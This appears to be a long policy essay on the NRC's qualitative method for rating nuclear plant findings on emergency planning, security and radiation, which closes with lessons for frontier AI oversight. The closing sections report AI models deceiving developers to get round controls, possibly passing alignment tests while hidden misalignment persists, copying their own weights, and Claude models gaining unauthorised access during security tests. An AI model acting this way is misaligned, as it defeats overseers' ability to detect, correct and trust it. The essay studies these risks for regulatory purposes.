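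External flooding findings temporarily increased the use of Appendix M in the 2010s. The NRC does not explain in detail why its usual tools worked poorly for these findings, but it gives a general example that fits. If the frequency of a triggering event is very uncertain and the plant's protection would probably fail, the result depends almost entirely on the frequency the analyst picks, and a small change in that frequency can change the NRC's response.

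The NRC had a dedicated method, Appendix O, for findings about FLEX equipment, the portable pumps and generators that plants keep for extreme events. It sometimes judged the method inappropriate, partly because analysts knew too little about how reliable the equipment was or how well people would perform using it outside the control room. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (January 2019) described work on this problem as continuing. The 2024 edition says that the problem has been largely addressed, so the argument for rating such findings by judgement is now weaker.

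Nobody had anticipated that a plant might ship radioactive material in the wrong kind of package, so Appendix D had no way to rate the mistake. The staff used Appendix M while they wrote a rule for such mistakes, which is now in Appendix D.

This last use is the easiest to defend, because the NRC relied on judgement only until it had a rule. The NRC says it may need to develop a new tool whenever a type of finding becomes more frequent. But the attributes are poorly suited to a truckload of waste. Much of the guidance on defence in depth concerns reactor cores, containments and backup systems, so a panel rating a shipment would have to rely more on the other attributes or argue by analogy.

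### Is a poor estimate better than none?

The method drew criticism from inside and outside the agency. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Non-Quantitative Significance Determination Process* (2016), a draft revision, reported feedback that the 2012 version might have led to "less than optimal decision making". The Commission had separately told the staff to consider whether qualitative factors needed clearer guidance to make the process more transparent and predictable.

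The most damaging complaint is that managers can use the method to reach a colour they already prefer, without a defensible estimate. The staff took this possibility seriously and warned in the 2016 draft against using Appendix M when existing tools "yield a result that may be different than what is desired", though the warning does not show that anyone had misused the method.

The NRC defends the method as a compromise between accounting for uncertainty and acting in time. A calculation can take far longer than a decision about extra inspection justifies, and the extra time may not make the result more certain. The NRC distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty. Analysts may be unsure of a number in the model, such as a failure rate, or of an assumption, such as the day on which a valve stopped working. They can test both by trying other values. But if the model leaves out a source of risk,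 recalculating won't reveal it. Defence in depth is meant to protect against such unknown failures, which is a good reason to consider it separately.

These are strong arguments for having a fallback, but they are weaker as a defence of how the panel chooses a colour, because the panel still has to judge the same uncertain facts. In the flood example, a manager who votes for White has in effect decided that the flood is very rare or that the barriers would probably work. If that judgement appeared as a number, the licensee could say which assumption it disputed and show how a different value would change the colour. This is harder to do when the judgement is spread across seven boxes of text.

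Some of the panel's procedures add to the problem. Another qualified risk analyst must review a detailed calculation of core-damage frequency, but the NRC sets no equivalent requirement for a qualitative rating. The preliminary letter must explain the basis for the rating in enough detail for the licensee to understand it, but it may not include any part of the panel's file, including the completed attribute form. Under the panel's worksheet, staff who used a qualitative appendix must not use core-damage frequency when they summarise the licensee's initial views, even though a licensee whose own risk model gives a low figure may well want to lead with it.

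### The 2016 proposal

In 2016, the staff drafted a formal replacement called an integrated risk-informed decision-making framework. It would apply in three cases: when the NRC had no quantitative tool, when its tool could not handle the complexity of the finding, or when developing or applying additional tools would take extensive resources. The staff gave accidental nuclear chain reactions and spent fuel pool problems as examples of the first case, and natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes as examples of the last.

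The framework kept the existing attributes and added three more: compliance with regulatory guidelines, the licensee's monitoring of its own performance, and any plant-wide weakness the NRC had already identified. Most attributes had a numbered list of criteria.

The staff would first set upper and lower limits on the colour. They would then rate the fault's influence on each relevant attribute as low, medium or high. Low meant that the equipment could still do its job fully, and high meant that it could not. A low rating rose to medium if the fault affected two or three of the attribute's criteria, and to high if it affected more than three. A medium rating rose to high if the fault affected two or more.

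The attributes had equal weight, to avoid subjective arguments about which mattered most. They changed the preliminary colour as follows, but never beyond the upper limit:

| Attributes that apply | Effect on the preliminary colour |
|---|---|
| None | No change |
| One or two of low importance | No change |
| One low and one medium | May stay the same |
| Two medium | May rise |
| One or more high | Should rise |

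The NRC wanted "objective and reliable" decisions, and the rules would have left two panels that agreed on all the inputs much less room to differ. But the rules had serious faults. The staff did not explain how to choose the preliminary colour between the two limits, so much of the judgement would have moved to an earlier, less visible step.

Counting criteria could also give trivial effects a serious rating. Suppose a fault touched four of the seven criteria for defence in depth, but the equipment still worked perfectly. The attribute would start as low, rise to high because of the count, and move a White finding to Yellow if the upper limit allowed it.

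The weights were not really equal either. Defence in depth and recovery had seven criteria each, while exposure time had only one, which was whether the fault had lasted more than about six months, so a low rating for exposure time could never rise. A single fact could also count several times. If a fault put the plant in a condition its safety analysis did not cover, that bore on defence in depth, compliance and recovery, and probably on safety margin too.

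The framework would have handled the hypothetical flood badly. The missing seals would provide no protection, so the degree of degradation would be high and the finding would be Yellow, the upper limit. One passage allowed a lower colour when the only relevant attribute was of low or medium importance, but nothing let a good recovery plan offset a high rating elsewhere. The rating would be repeatable because the rules gave no weight to the temporary barriers, the most important fact in the case.

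The staff abandoned the framework. The NRC attributes this to feedback from inside and outside the agency, improvements it had meanwhile made to the rest of the significance process, and less frequent use of Appendix M as flooding findings declined. It chose a more limited update instead, and published a draft for industry comment at a public meeting in October 2018.

### What the later revisions changed

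That draft of the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* shows the edits to the 2012 text. In 2012, staff could use Appendix M when other tools could not produce a reasonable estimate within 90 days. This test was concrete, but it meant that a finding could qualify for judgement because its analysis was slow. In the version issued in January 2019, the test is whether a reliable and efficient evaluation is possible with the information readily available. The new version also replaces a "worst case" initial estimate with a reasonably cautious one, and gives several pages of guidance on the attributes, where the 2012 text had about a line for each.

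The 2019 revision improved the entry conditions, gave panels a common vocabulary, and avoided the worst of the 2016 proposal, including the extra attributes that would have counted the same facts twice. But it did not answer the central criticism, because panels still have no stated method for getting from the attributes to a colour. The 2016 draft would have required training for everyone who used the significance process, including managers on the panels. The NRC's *Change Notice 19-002* (2019) says the 2019 documents needed no special training, although panel members must take a general online course on significance decisions once.

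The October 2024 revision made only editorial changes. The NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-016* (2026) lists a new version of Appendix M, dated 30 April 2026, among the documents the agency reissued when it changed the test for minor issues. According to the NRC, that change does not affect possible greater-than-Green findings, the only ones judged against the attributes. The agency also did not change the method's rationale, and in July its *Table of Contents* (2026) still listed the October 2024 technical basis as current.

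A procedural change from April could make these ratings harder to contest. Morgan Lewis notes that when the NRC needs no more information, it can now hold a "choice call" before issuing a preliminary decision, to ask whether the licensee wants to respond. If the licensee says yes, it receives the preliminary letter and can reply as before; otherwise the NRC goes straight to a final rating. A licensee can often compare a calculated rating with its own risk model before it answers, but under Appendix M the reasoning is the panel's written judgement, and the licensee would have to decide whether to respond before reading it.

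## How well the qualitative ratings have worked

The NRC designed its security ratings to reveal declining performance early enough for inspectors to step in before it becomes unacceptable. That aim suggests four tests for any method without a core-damage number: more serious colours should correspond to greater danger, different assessors should reach the same colour from the same facts, ratings should come early enough to be useful, and licensees should perform better afterwards. The NRC measures timeliness every year. It has much less evidence on whether assessors agree or licensees improve, and almost none on whether the colours match the danger.

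### What inspectors have found

Since 2015, the NRC has issued about 70 percent fewer greater-than-Green findings a year than it averaged from 2000 to 2014, according to King. That figure combines all seven cornerstones, and King gives no separate counts for emergency preparedness, radiation protection or security. King attributes much of the fall to plant modifications that made equipment failures less risky, but those modifications cannot have lowered the colour of findings about faulty emergency plans or overexposed workers. Some of the fall also reflects a change in the NRC's own rules, because the agency re-evaluated its security thresholds.

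Performance indicators improved even more. The average number of indicators outside Green each year fell 86 percent between the same periods, and every one from 2015 to 2024 involved a disturbance to plant operation. No plant's indicator for drills, radiation or security went outside Green in those ten years. That is a good record, but licensees report the figures themselves, and the only security indicator measures whether intrusion detection equipment is available. An indicator that stays Green at every plant for a decade also cannot distinguish excellent plants from adequate ones.

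For security, the NRC publishes yearly totals. In 2025 it carried out 162 inspections at power plants and two fuel facilities, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. They produced 64 findings, none of them greater-than-Green. The power plants accounted for 61:

| Subject | Inspection procedures completed | Findings |
|---|---|---|
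| Cybersecurity | 26 | 41 |
| Protective strategy | 22 | 6 |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | 5 |
| Access control | 53 | 3 |
| Access authorisation | 12 | 2 |
| Control of nuclear material | 25 | 2 |
| Equipment testing and maintenance | 15 | 1 |
| Fitness for duty | 12 | 1 |
| Training, plan changes and target sets | 102 | 0 |

Two of the 61 were violations that led to escalated enforcement. The NRC gives such a violation a severity level instead of a colour when, for example, it was wilful or obstructed oversight. The absence of White, Yellow and Red findings therefore does not mean inspectors found nothing serious.

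The total was 48 percent lower than in 2024. The number of inspections fell by only 10 percent, mainly because of a government shutdown. The NRC attributes the drop in findings to large reductions in those on cybersecurity, access control and equipment, and to its own shift towards "more risk-informed" inspection. In June 2025 it told security inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples unless a plant was performing badly. Better security may explain some of the drop, but inspectors also examined fewer samples.

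### Failed mock attacks

Force-on-force exercises come closest to testing the security ratings against reality. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of them, including those at a fuel facility, and judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. An ineffective exercise is one in which the licensee did not show it could carry out its protective strategy. There were eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, never more than two in a year. These numbers are too small to show a trend. If the 2025 exercises were independent trials, two failures in 33 would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1 to 20 percent.

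All eight failures received Green findings, which are less severe than the White finding the NRC eventually gave Quad Cities for its failed exercise. The later failures may have been less serious, but their details are secret. Even so, a Green rating for any failure of the whole protective strategy is hard to reconcile with the general security matrix, where leaving a full shift unable to do its job counts as high impact and can be rated Yellow.

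The NRC will soon stop assigning colours to failed exercises. NRC staff proposed in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that an ineffective exercise should no longer count as a performance deficiency. They argued that simulated weapons and pauses can distort the result, and that labels such as "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. Licensees would still have to correct the weaknesses, and inspectors would check a sample of the corrections. The Commission approved the change in April 2026.

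The staff modelled this partly on emergency drills, where a licensee that overlooks a serious mistake can receive a White finding. They say inspectors would still rate other security deficiencies as appropriate, but they describe no specific penalty for failing to recognise a weakness after a security exercise. Without such a penalty, a licensee has less reason to be honest about a poor performance.

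### Whether assessors agree

The NRC has a yearly measure called "predictability and repeatability of significance determination results". It was Green from 2020 to 2025, even though experienced NRC staff disagreed about the 2022 finding on the unlocked door.

Inspectors had also found the old security charts too complex and open to interpretation, according to a 2025 NRC meeting record. Industry representatives made similar complaints. In *BSSDP Industry Insights for Phase II* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, proposed distinguishing individual human errors from faulty programmes. The NRC adopted that distinction in July 2026. The new rules are more specific, but under the averaging rule inspectors can still reach different colours by counting different criteria.

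Outside auditors have found inconsistency too, mostly in the lower ratings. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended analysing why the NRC's regions differed in their oversight results. King cites that audit when describing the regional gap in Green findings. An earlier audit by the NRC's Inspector General helped prompt the agency to create Appendix M.

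King argues that greater-than-Green findings are more consistent because they receive more scrutiny. Scrutiny should catch errors, but it produces only one agreed answer for each case, so it cannot show whether a second panel would have reached the same one. The NRC could test this by giving separate panels the same files from past cases with the original colours removed. Agreement is probably better for emergency plans and radiation doses than for security, because their rules are more specific, but this is a guess from the wording of the rules, and the same trial could check it at little expense.

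### Whether ratings arrive in time

In 2023 the NRC settled 17 potentially greater-than-Green findings and missed its 255-day goal on three, according to its *Calendar Year 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report*. The NRC blamed one delay, at the Browns Ferry plant, mainly on the licensee, which was slow to provide evidence about causes. At V.C. Summer, the staff had trouble identifying what the licensee had done wrong, and several acting senior inspectors could not complete the review.

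The NRC marked its own timeliness Yellow because three of 17 ratings were late. It had also marked timeliness Yellow in its *Calendar Year 2020 ROP Self-Assessment Metrics Report* and in the 2021 and 2022 editions. The measure then returned to Green. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2024* (Aird, 2025) lists resident inspector staffing as the only measure that was not Green that year. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports five measures that were not Green, but timeliness was not one of them.

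These figures combine all cornerstones, so they do not show whether a flowchart is faster than a calculation. The 2022 security cases suggest that it is not always faster, since assessing the vehicle barrier finding took so much work that it required contractors.

Even a rating that meets the goal can lead to a slow response. The NRC allows itself another 180 days to complete the extra inspection after the licensee says it is ready. If it used all the time in both goals, the inspection would end more than 14 months after someone identified the issue, not counting the time the licensee took to prepare. The licensee has to fix the immediate fault much sooner. But the extra inspection examines why it occurred, and similar weaknesses elsewhere in the plant could go unnoticed in the meantime.

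### Whether licensees improve

Few plants keep a poor rating for long. In its 2025 assessments, the NRC placed five reactors in Column 2 of the Action Matrix and none in Columns 3 to 5. In 2023 it completed 13 extra inspections, all within the 180-day goal. This suggests that licensees usually satisfy inspectors after a White finding, though it does not show that the rating caused the improvement. A plant rated after an unusually bad year would tend to do better the next year anyway. To separate the two effects, the NRC would need to compare plants just above a threshold with similar plants just below it.

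The colour ratings should also encourage licensees to find faults before an inspector does. That did not happen at the two plants where backup power for security equipment had failed. According to the NRC, the fault was in both licensees' maintenance records, but neither recognised how much it mattered or gave the repair priority.

### Does a White mean the same thing everywhere?

A White finding has the same effect in the Action Matrix whether it concerns equipment or security. GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants* describes two plants in Column 2. Calvert Cliffs Unit 1 was there because staff had let foreign material into an emergency diesel generator, which failed during a test in February 2022. Davis-Besse was there because of a 2021 security finding whose details the NRC withheld. The public could see that both plants needed extra inspection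 but could not tell whether the two faults were equally dangerous.

Emergency-plan findings are hard to compare with the generator finding because the NRC assumes an accident has happened when it rates emergency plans, whereas for the generator it estimates how much likelier an accident became. A rough calculation can compare them by expected harm. Suppose a plant has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance each year of a large early release of radioactive material, and a fault in its emergency plan would double the harm from such a release. If the fault lasts a year, it adds as much expected harm as raising the annual release frequency by 10⁻⁶, which is the boundary between White and Yellow for equipment. A fault that increased the harm by a tenth would be equivalent to 10⁻⁷, the boundary between Green and White.

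These results are close to the NRC's actual ratings, which are Yellow for losing one of the main emergency functions and White for degrading it. If the same faults lasted only a week, the figures would be about 50 times smaller and both would be Green, but the NRC's rules could still rate them Yellow and White. The numbers in this example are invented, and a plant with a lower release frequency would have lower figures. Still, the example suggests that the single scale is reasonable for emergency planning faults that last months or years, but too severe for many brief ones.

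Emergency plans exist partly because risk models may be wrong, which is a good reason not to multiply faults in the plans by a calculated accident probability in practice. The NRC would then be relying on the models to decide how much attention to give the protection against their errors. At a plant whose model predicted very few releases, almost any fault in the emergency plan would be rated Green.

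The NRC also uses the colours mainly to decide how much to inspect, and poor management can cause both a broken generator and a neglected siren. On that view, the two faults can share a colour as long as they justify a similar amount of inspection.

The case against equal treatment has become stronger since May 2026, because the new entry rules for Column 3 make the line between White and Yellow matter more. That line is a calculated value for the generator but a policy judgement for the emergency plan. The treatment is also not fully equal at the top of the scale, because faults in an emergency plan and faults rated under the security matrix cannot be Red.

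Radiation findings add a different problem because they are hard to compare with findings about accident risk. If a worker receives 8 rem, the finding is White because of that exposure, while the White finding for the generator concerns an accident that did not happen and probably never would have. Any calculation comparing the two depends on a judgement about how much one worker's exposure matters relative to a tiny chance of a disaster.

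It therefore makes sense to assign inspectors by colour, but findings of the same colour are not necessarily equally dangerous. The NRC could reduce confusion by publishing, beside each colour, how long the fault lasted and whether the rating assumed an accident. It could do this for security findings without describing the weakness.

### The 2026 inspection cuts

In March and April 2026, the Commission approved the largest reduction in inspections since the oversight process began. King gives the yearly hours for a typical site with two reactors:

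| Area | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 48% |
| Indicators, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 | 49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 38% |

Emergency preparedness, radiation protection and security together lose 48 percent of their hours, compared with 30 percent for reactor safety. These percentages somewhat overstate the cuts, because the "before" hours are for an average number of samples and the "after" hours are for the minimum. The security figure is also the lowest of the staff's estimates, which went up to 170 hours.

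Inspectors will now carry out three emergency preparedness procedures every two years instead of every year. They will check licensees' drill statistics only every two years. In radiation protection, four procedures replace seven, and inspectors can complete one of the four remotely, including reviews of internal doses. In security, two new procedures replace eight of the previous 11, and cybersecurity inspections will take place every three years instead of every two.

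The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains the decision by saying that some areas took up a lot of inspection time but produced "very few findings or safety benefits". It also praises licensees' practices in emergency preparedness, radiation protection and security. When NRC (2026) announced the decision, Chairman Ho Nieh said the changes "right-size our oversight program" and reflect the industry's high level of safety. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the agency can preserve the goals of security inspection with about half the resources.

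The NRC did not apply this reasoning consistently. Cybersecurity produced two-thirds of the security findings at power plants in 2025, yet the NRC reduced cybersecurity inspections too. The staff argue that a new programme naturally produces many findings at first and that compliance has improved. They also concede that less frequent inspections could delay the discovery of problems that licensees miss, while plants are installing more digital equipment.

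King also acknowledges that without large team inspections, the NRC may miss some hidden faults, and that less inspection could delay the discovery of early signs of decline. The official who signed King's paper for Region III, one of the NRC's four regional offices, recorded a non-concurrence about the new screening for minor issues. The NRC has not published the objection.

### Handing the exercises to licensees

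The Commission chose fewer NRC-run mock attacks than its staff had recommended. The staff wanted the NRC to run two exercises at each plant every three years, warning that a single exercise might end quickly or test only one line of attack. The Commission kept one NRC-run exercise, along with an inspection of one that the licensee runs. It also decided that after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC should only observe a single exercise run by the licensee. The staff must explain their plan for the transition by June 2028.

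Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) describes the result as a phase-out of NRC-led drills. The NRC has conducted force-on-force exercises since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). During the phase-out, licensees may write the scenarios for the remaining NRC-run exercises, using targets and attack methods that the NRC selects, but the NRC must approve each scenario. The NRC also plans to limit how many of the attackers' capabilities a scenario can include, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. It plans to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly.

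The Union of Concerned Scientists sees this as the culmination of a decade of changes made under industry pressure. Its *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) stresses that Congress required the exercises after the September 2001 attacks for independent testing. Under the law, the Commission "shall conduct" security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises at least every three years, and must reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

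The NRC staff say the agency will address conflicts of interest by reviewing and approving the scenarios. That is a reasonable safeguard while the NRC still selects the targets and runs the exercise. It would be much weaker if inspectors only watched, because a licensee that controlled the mock attackers could make them less aggressive without changing the written scenario. The industry supports removing the pass-or-fail result, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's members said doing so "promotes a more constructive oversight model". They may be right that licensees learn more when they are not defending a score. But if both changes were made, the public would lose the only regular result that showed whether a plant's defences had worked against attackers the plant did not choose.

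### Why there are so few findings

The NRC treats a low number of findings mainly as evidence that plants are performing well. The number could also be low because inspectors are missing faults, or because the thresholds are too high for serious faults to register. Each of these three explanations has some support.

The best evidence for good performance comes from events that do not depend on inspectors. Since 2000, the yearly number of accident precursors (events or faults that significantly raised the chance of core damage) has fallen by about 60 percent. Emergency shutdowns have roughly halved, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. These figures measure how well the plants run and how reliable their equipment is, but they provide little evidence of whether staff can warn the public, measure a worker's dose or stop an intruder, areas where the NRC made some of its deepest cuts.

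For these areas the NRC relies on inspection results and the licensees' own statistics. The strongest evidence in its favour is King's review of which inspections found serious problems. The review covered ten years of findings made under the procedure for checking how licensees identify and fix problems. Of the 972 findings, 12 were White, and the large team inspections held every two years had found none of those 12. The NRC can probably drop the team inspections without missing many serious faults. This is much better evidence than a low total, because it shows that other inspections were finding what the team inspections missed.

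The pandemic provides evidence that inspectors miss faults when they inspect less. In 2020, inspectors spent less time at plants, and the number of Green findings they identified reached its lowest point. It rose again as inspections recovered. The number of findings that came to light without an inspector, for example when equipment failed, changed much less, so the faults were probably still there in 2020 and inspectors found fewer of them.

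Emergency plans and security are especially vulnerable to this problem because most of their faults don't show up in routine tests, as a broken pump would. A wrong evacuation procedure can go unnoticed for years. For example, inspectors missed one of the backup power failures for more than a year, and it came to light only because the plant happened to lose outside power.

The NRC could estimate how many faults its inspections miss by sending two teams to inspect the same plant independently. Suppose one team finds ten faults, the other finds eight, and four faults are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40 percent. If its eight faults are also 40 percent of the total, the plant has about 20 faults. The teams found 14 different faults between them, so they missed about six. The estimate would be too low if some faults were much harder to find than others,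 but it would still be more informative than a count from one team.

The case that thresholds are too high is strongest for security. King acknowledges that changed thresholds explain part of the fall in greater-than-Green findings, and every failed exercise since 2018 has been Green. In the other areas, the recent cap on ten planning standards and the new Green rating for near misses in radiation protection will also reduce the number of White findings, whatever happens at the plants. Because the NRC staff can now change rating methods without the Commission's approval, the thresholds may also change more often.

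A low number of serious security findings is therefore weak evidence that defences are strong. In emergency preparedness and radiation protection, a decade of Green indicators makes good performance more plausible, but the NRC has not ruled out missed faults well enough for a low number of findings alone to justify cuts of 56 and 36 percent.

### Will the NRC notice if performance declines?

The NRC plans to review the new programme's effects by December 2028. It will struggle to interpret the results because it changed the inspection hours, the colour thresholds and the test for minor issues within a few months of each other. All three changes would reduce the number of findings even if performance stayed the same or worsened slightly. King expects fewer Green findings and warns that outsiders may lose confidence as a result.

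A better design would have kept the old hours at a random group of plants for a few years and compared those plants with the rest. The NRC could still do something similar by restoring the old hours at some sites. It could also rate a sample of new findings under both the old and new rules to see how much of any fall came from the thresholds.

Much will depend on the resident inspectors, who are taking over work from regional specialists. Under the NRC's *Security Operations* (2026), they now spend 16 to 24 hours a year checking a plant's daily security and equipment. In 2023, 16 sites had resident positions filled less than 90 percent of the time, and turnover in Region IV reached almost 60 percent. Staffing has since improved, with nine sites below 90 percent in 2024 and seven in 2025. But the NRC as a whole lost 357 staff and hired 72 in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according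 to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. King also expects the cuts to leave fewer regional inspectors available to help when a plant gets into difficulty.

The Commission told the staff to adjust security oversight promptly if they see significant declines in performance, but it set no numerical threshold. In the letter the Senate Appropriations Committee published in September 2026, Murray and Kaptur asked how the NRC would detect worsening safety or "reduced regulatory visibility", and what baseline data it would use. They also asked for all the staff's non-concurrences. These are the right requests, since a decline in emergency planning or security could otherwise go unnoticed until something tested either one.

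### What no one has been able to test

No large reactor accident has occurred in the US since the ratings began in April 2000, so nobody knows whether a plant with a White finding for its emergency plan would have protected people less well than a plant with no such finding, or whether the faults rated Green would have mattered more. Drills test parts of the plan, but the public does not have to evacuate and nobody is exposed to radiation.

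The absence of an accident is also weak evidence that the oversight works. The US fleet has operated for roughly 2,500 reactor-years since 2000. If large accidents happened once every 1,000 reactor-years on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be about 8 percent. That rate is 100 times the core-damage frequency of the hypothetical plant in the earlier examples, so a clean record cannot confirm an estimate as low as the plant's. It is even weaker evidence of what would happen after an accident began.

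Even a real accident would test only one plant's plan, in one set of weather conditions and with one group of local officials. That would not be enough to show that the scale as a whole was right, though it could reveal that a rating was badly wrong.

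## What frontier AI oversight could use

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now work under several laws on serious risks. Nobody can calculate a model's chance of causing a catastrophe the way the NRC calculates core-damage frequency. A regulator that finds a fault in a developer's safety work must therefore decide how serious it is without such a number, as the NRC does for faults in emergency plans and security.

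### Who can make findings in December 2026

The European Commission has the widest powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. Under the EU AI Act, it has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require developers to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that helps them comply. Under its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the models that could do the most widespread harm, they commit to writing a safety framework, sorting risks into tiers and reporting serious incidents.

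In the US, the main laws are at state level. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), an office called DIGIT in the Department of Financial Services and a new unit under the attorney general will apply it. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

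Outside reviewers also make findings, but they cannot enforce them. The most active is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

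| Who | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | A fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or withdrawal of the model |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
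| METR | None | Publishing its conclusions |

None of these bodies has a published scale like the NRC's, which gives each finding a severity rating and each rating a set response. The European code does set shorter deadlines for some kinds of harm, but its risk tiers describe what a model could do, not how badly a developer has failed. California's law bases the size of a penalty on the severity of the violation but has no scale for measuring severity. Nobody seems to have proposed borrowing the NRC's qualitative methods for frontier AI, although a little-known proposal may exist in the large literature comparing AI with nuclear power.

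### How METR judged a risk without a number

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the catastrophic risks from the company's own models. The part on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) argues mainly through verbal claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment of a kind Anthropic has not detected is "very unlikely". The report gives four supporting claims, and in each it rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on grounds such as experience with earlier models and alignment test results.

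Four moderate claims can add up to a strong one if they are independent enough. Suppose each piece of evidence would halve the odds of hidden misalignment on its own. Four independent pieces would cut the odds by a factor of 16. But if all four relied on tests that a deceptive model could pass, they could all be wrong for the same reason, and together they might do little more than halve the odds.

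METR examined this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

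METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

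METR's practice has two advantages over the NRC's Appendix M, in which a panel weighs listed attributes and picks a colour. METR's reviewers give separate verdicts on the risk and on the evidence for it, and they name the consideration that matters most to the result. Naming it is especially useful when a rating is low because the model's capability is limited, since that reason is temporary. An NRC-style Green would not show that the rating might not hold for the next model.

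But METR has no fixed list of factors, no boundary between "low" and the next level up, and no set response to either level. The reviewers also described their October review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

### Ranking functions and assuming the worst

The NRC decided in advance which emergency functions matter most. For a frontier developer, a similar list might include:

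- recognising a dangerous capability before release
- stopping people from misusing the model
- protecting the model's weights, the numbers that define it, from theft
- halting an AI agent that is doing harm
- warning the authorities

Existing laws cover much of this. California, for example, requires large developers' safety frameworks to address the security of unreleased weights and the internal use of models, according to the National Law Review. But existing laws don't provide a ranking.

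Such a ranking could start from the judgement of specialists, as the NRC's did, without accident statistics. The body that issues it would need the power to impose it on developers who disagree. California mostly enforces frameworks that the developers write themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. A public ranking would at least force a regulator to decide how much internal deployment matters.

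The NRC's practice of rating a fault as if the emergency had begun suits AI oversight well, because nobody has a usable estimate of how often AI catastrophes will happen. A reviewer would ask whether the safeguard would have worked if an agent had tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, or if a customer had asked for help with a biological weapon.

Incident laws mostly classify events by their actual outcomes. Under California's SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations'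 systems during security tests. If nobody was hurt, events like these would probably fall outside most of SB 53's definition, however weak the controls were.

A regulator has to define an emergency before it can assume one. The NRC has four emergency classes with listed triggers. California's definition of a catastrophe requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. These categories are a useful start but too broad to test a particular safeguard against, so a regulator would still need to write a few concrete scenarios for each function. It should also set a minimum duration for faults, because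 assuming an emergency, as the NRC does, can make brief faults look too serious.

### Lost functions and real backups

Inspectors can tell a lost function from a degraded one only if they know how well it was supposed to work. Nuclear plants, for example, must notify the authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. AI laws set time limits for reports but hardly any for safeguards. None of the laws above specifies what share of dangerous requests a filter must block or how quickly a developer must be able to halt an agent.

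*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a hole in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The hole lasted eleven months, and Anthropic did not notice it at the time. After finding it, Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Whether the screening function was lost or only degraded depends on how much got through and what else would have caught it. Without a performance standard, two reviewers who agreed on those facts could still choose different ratings.

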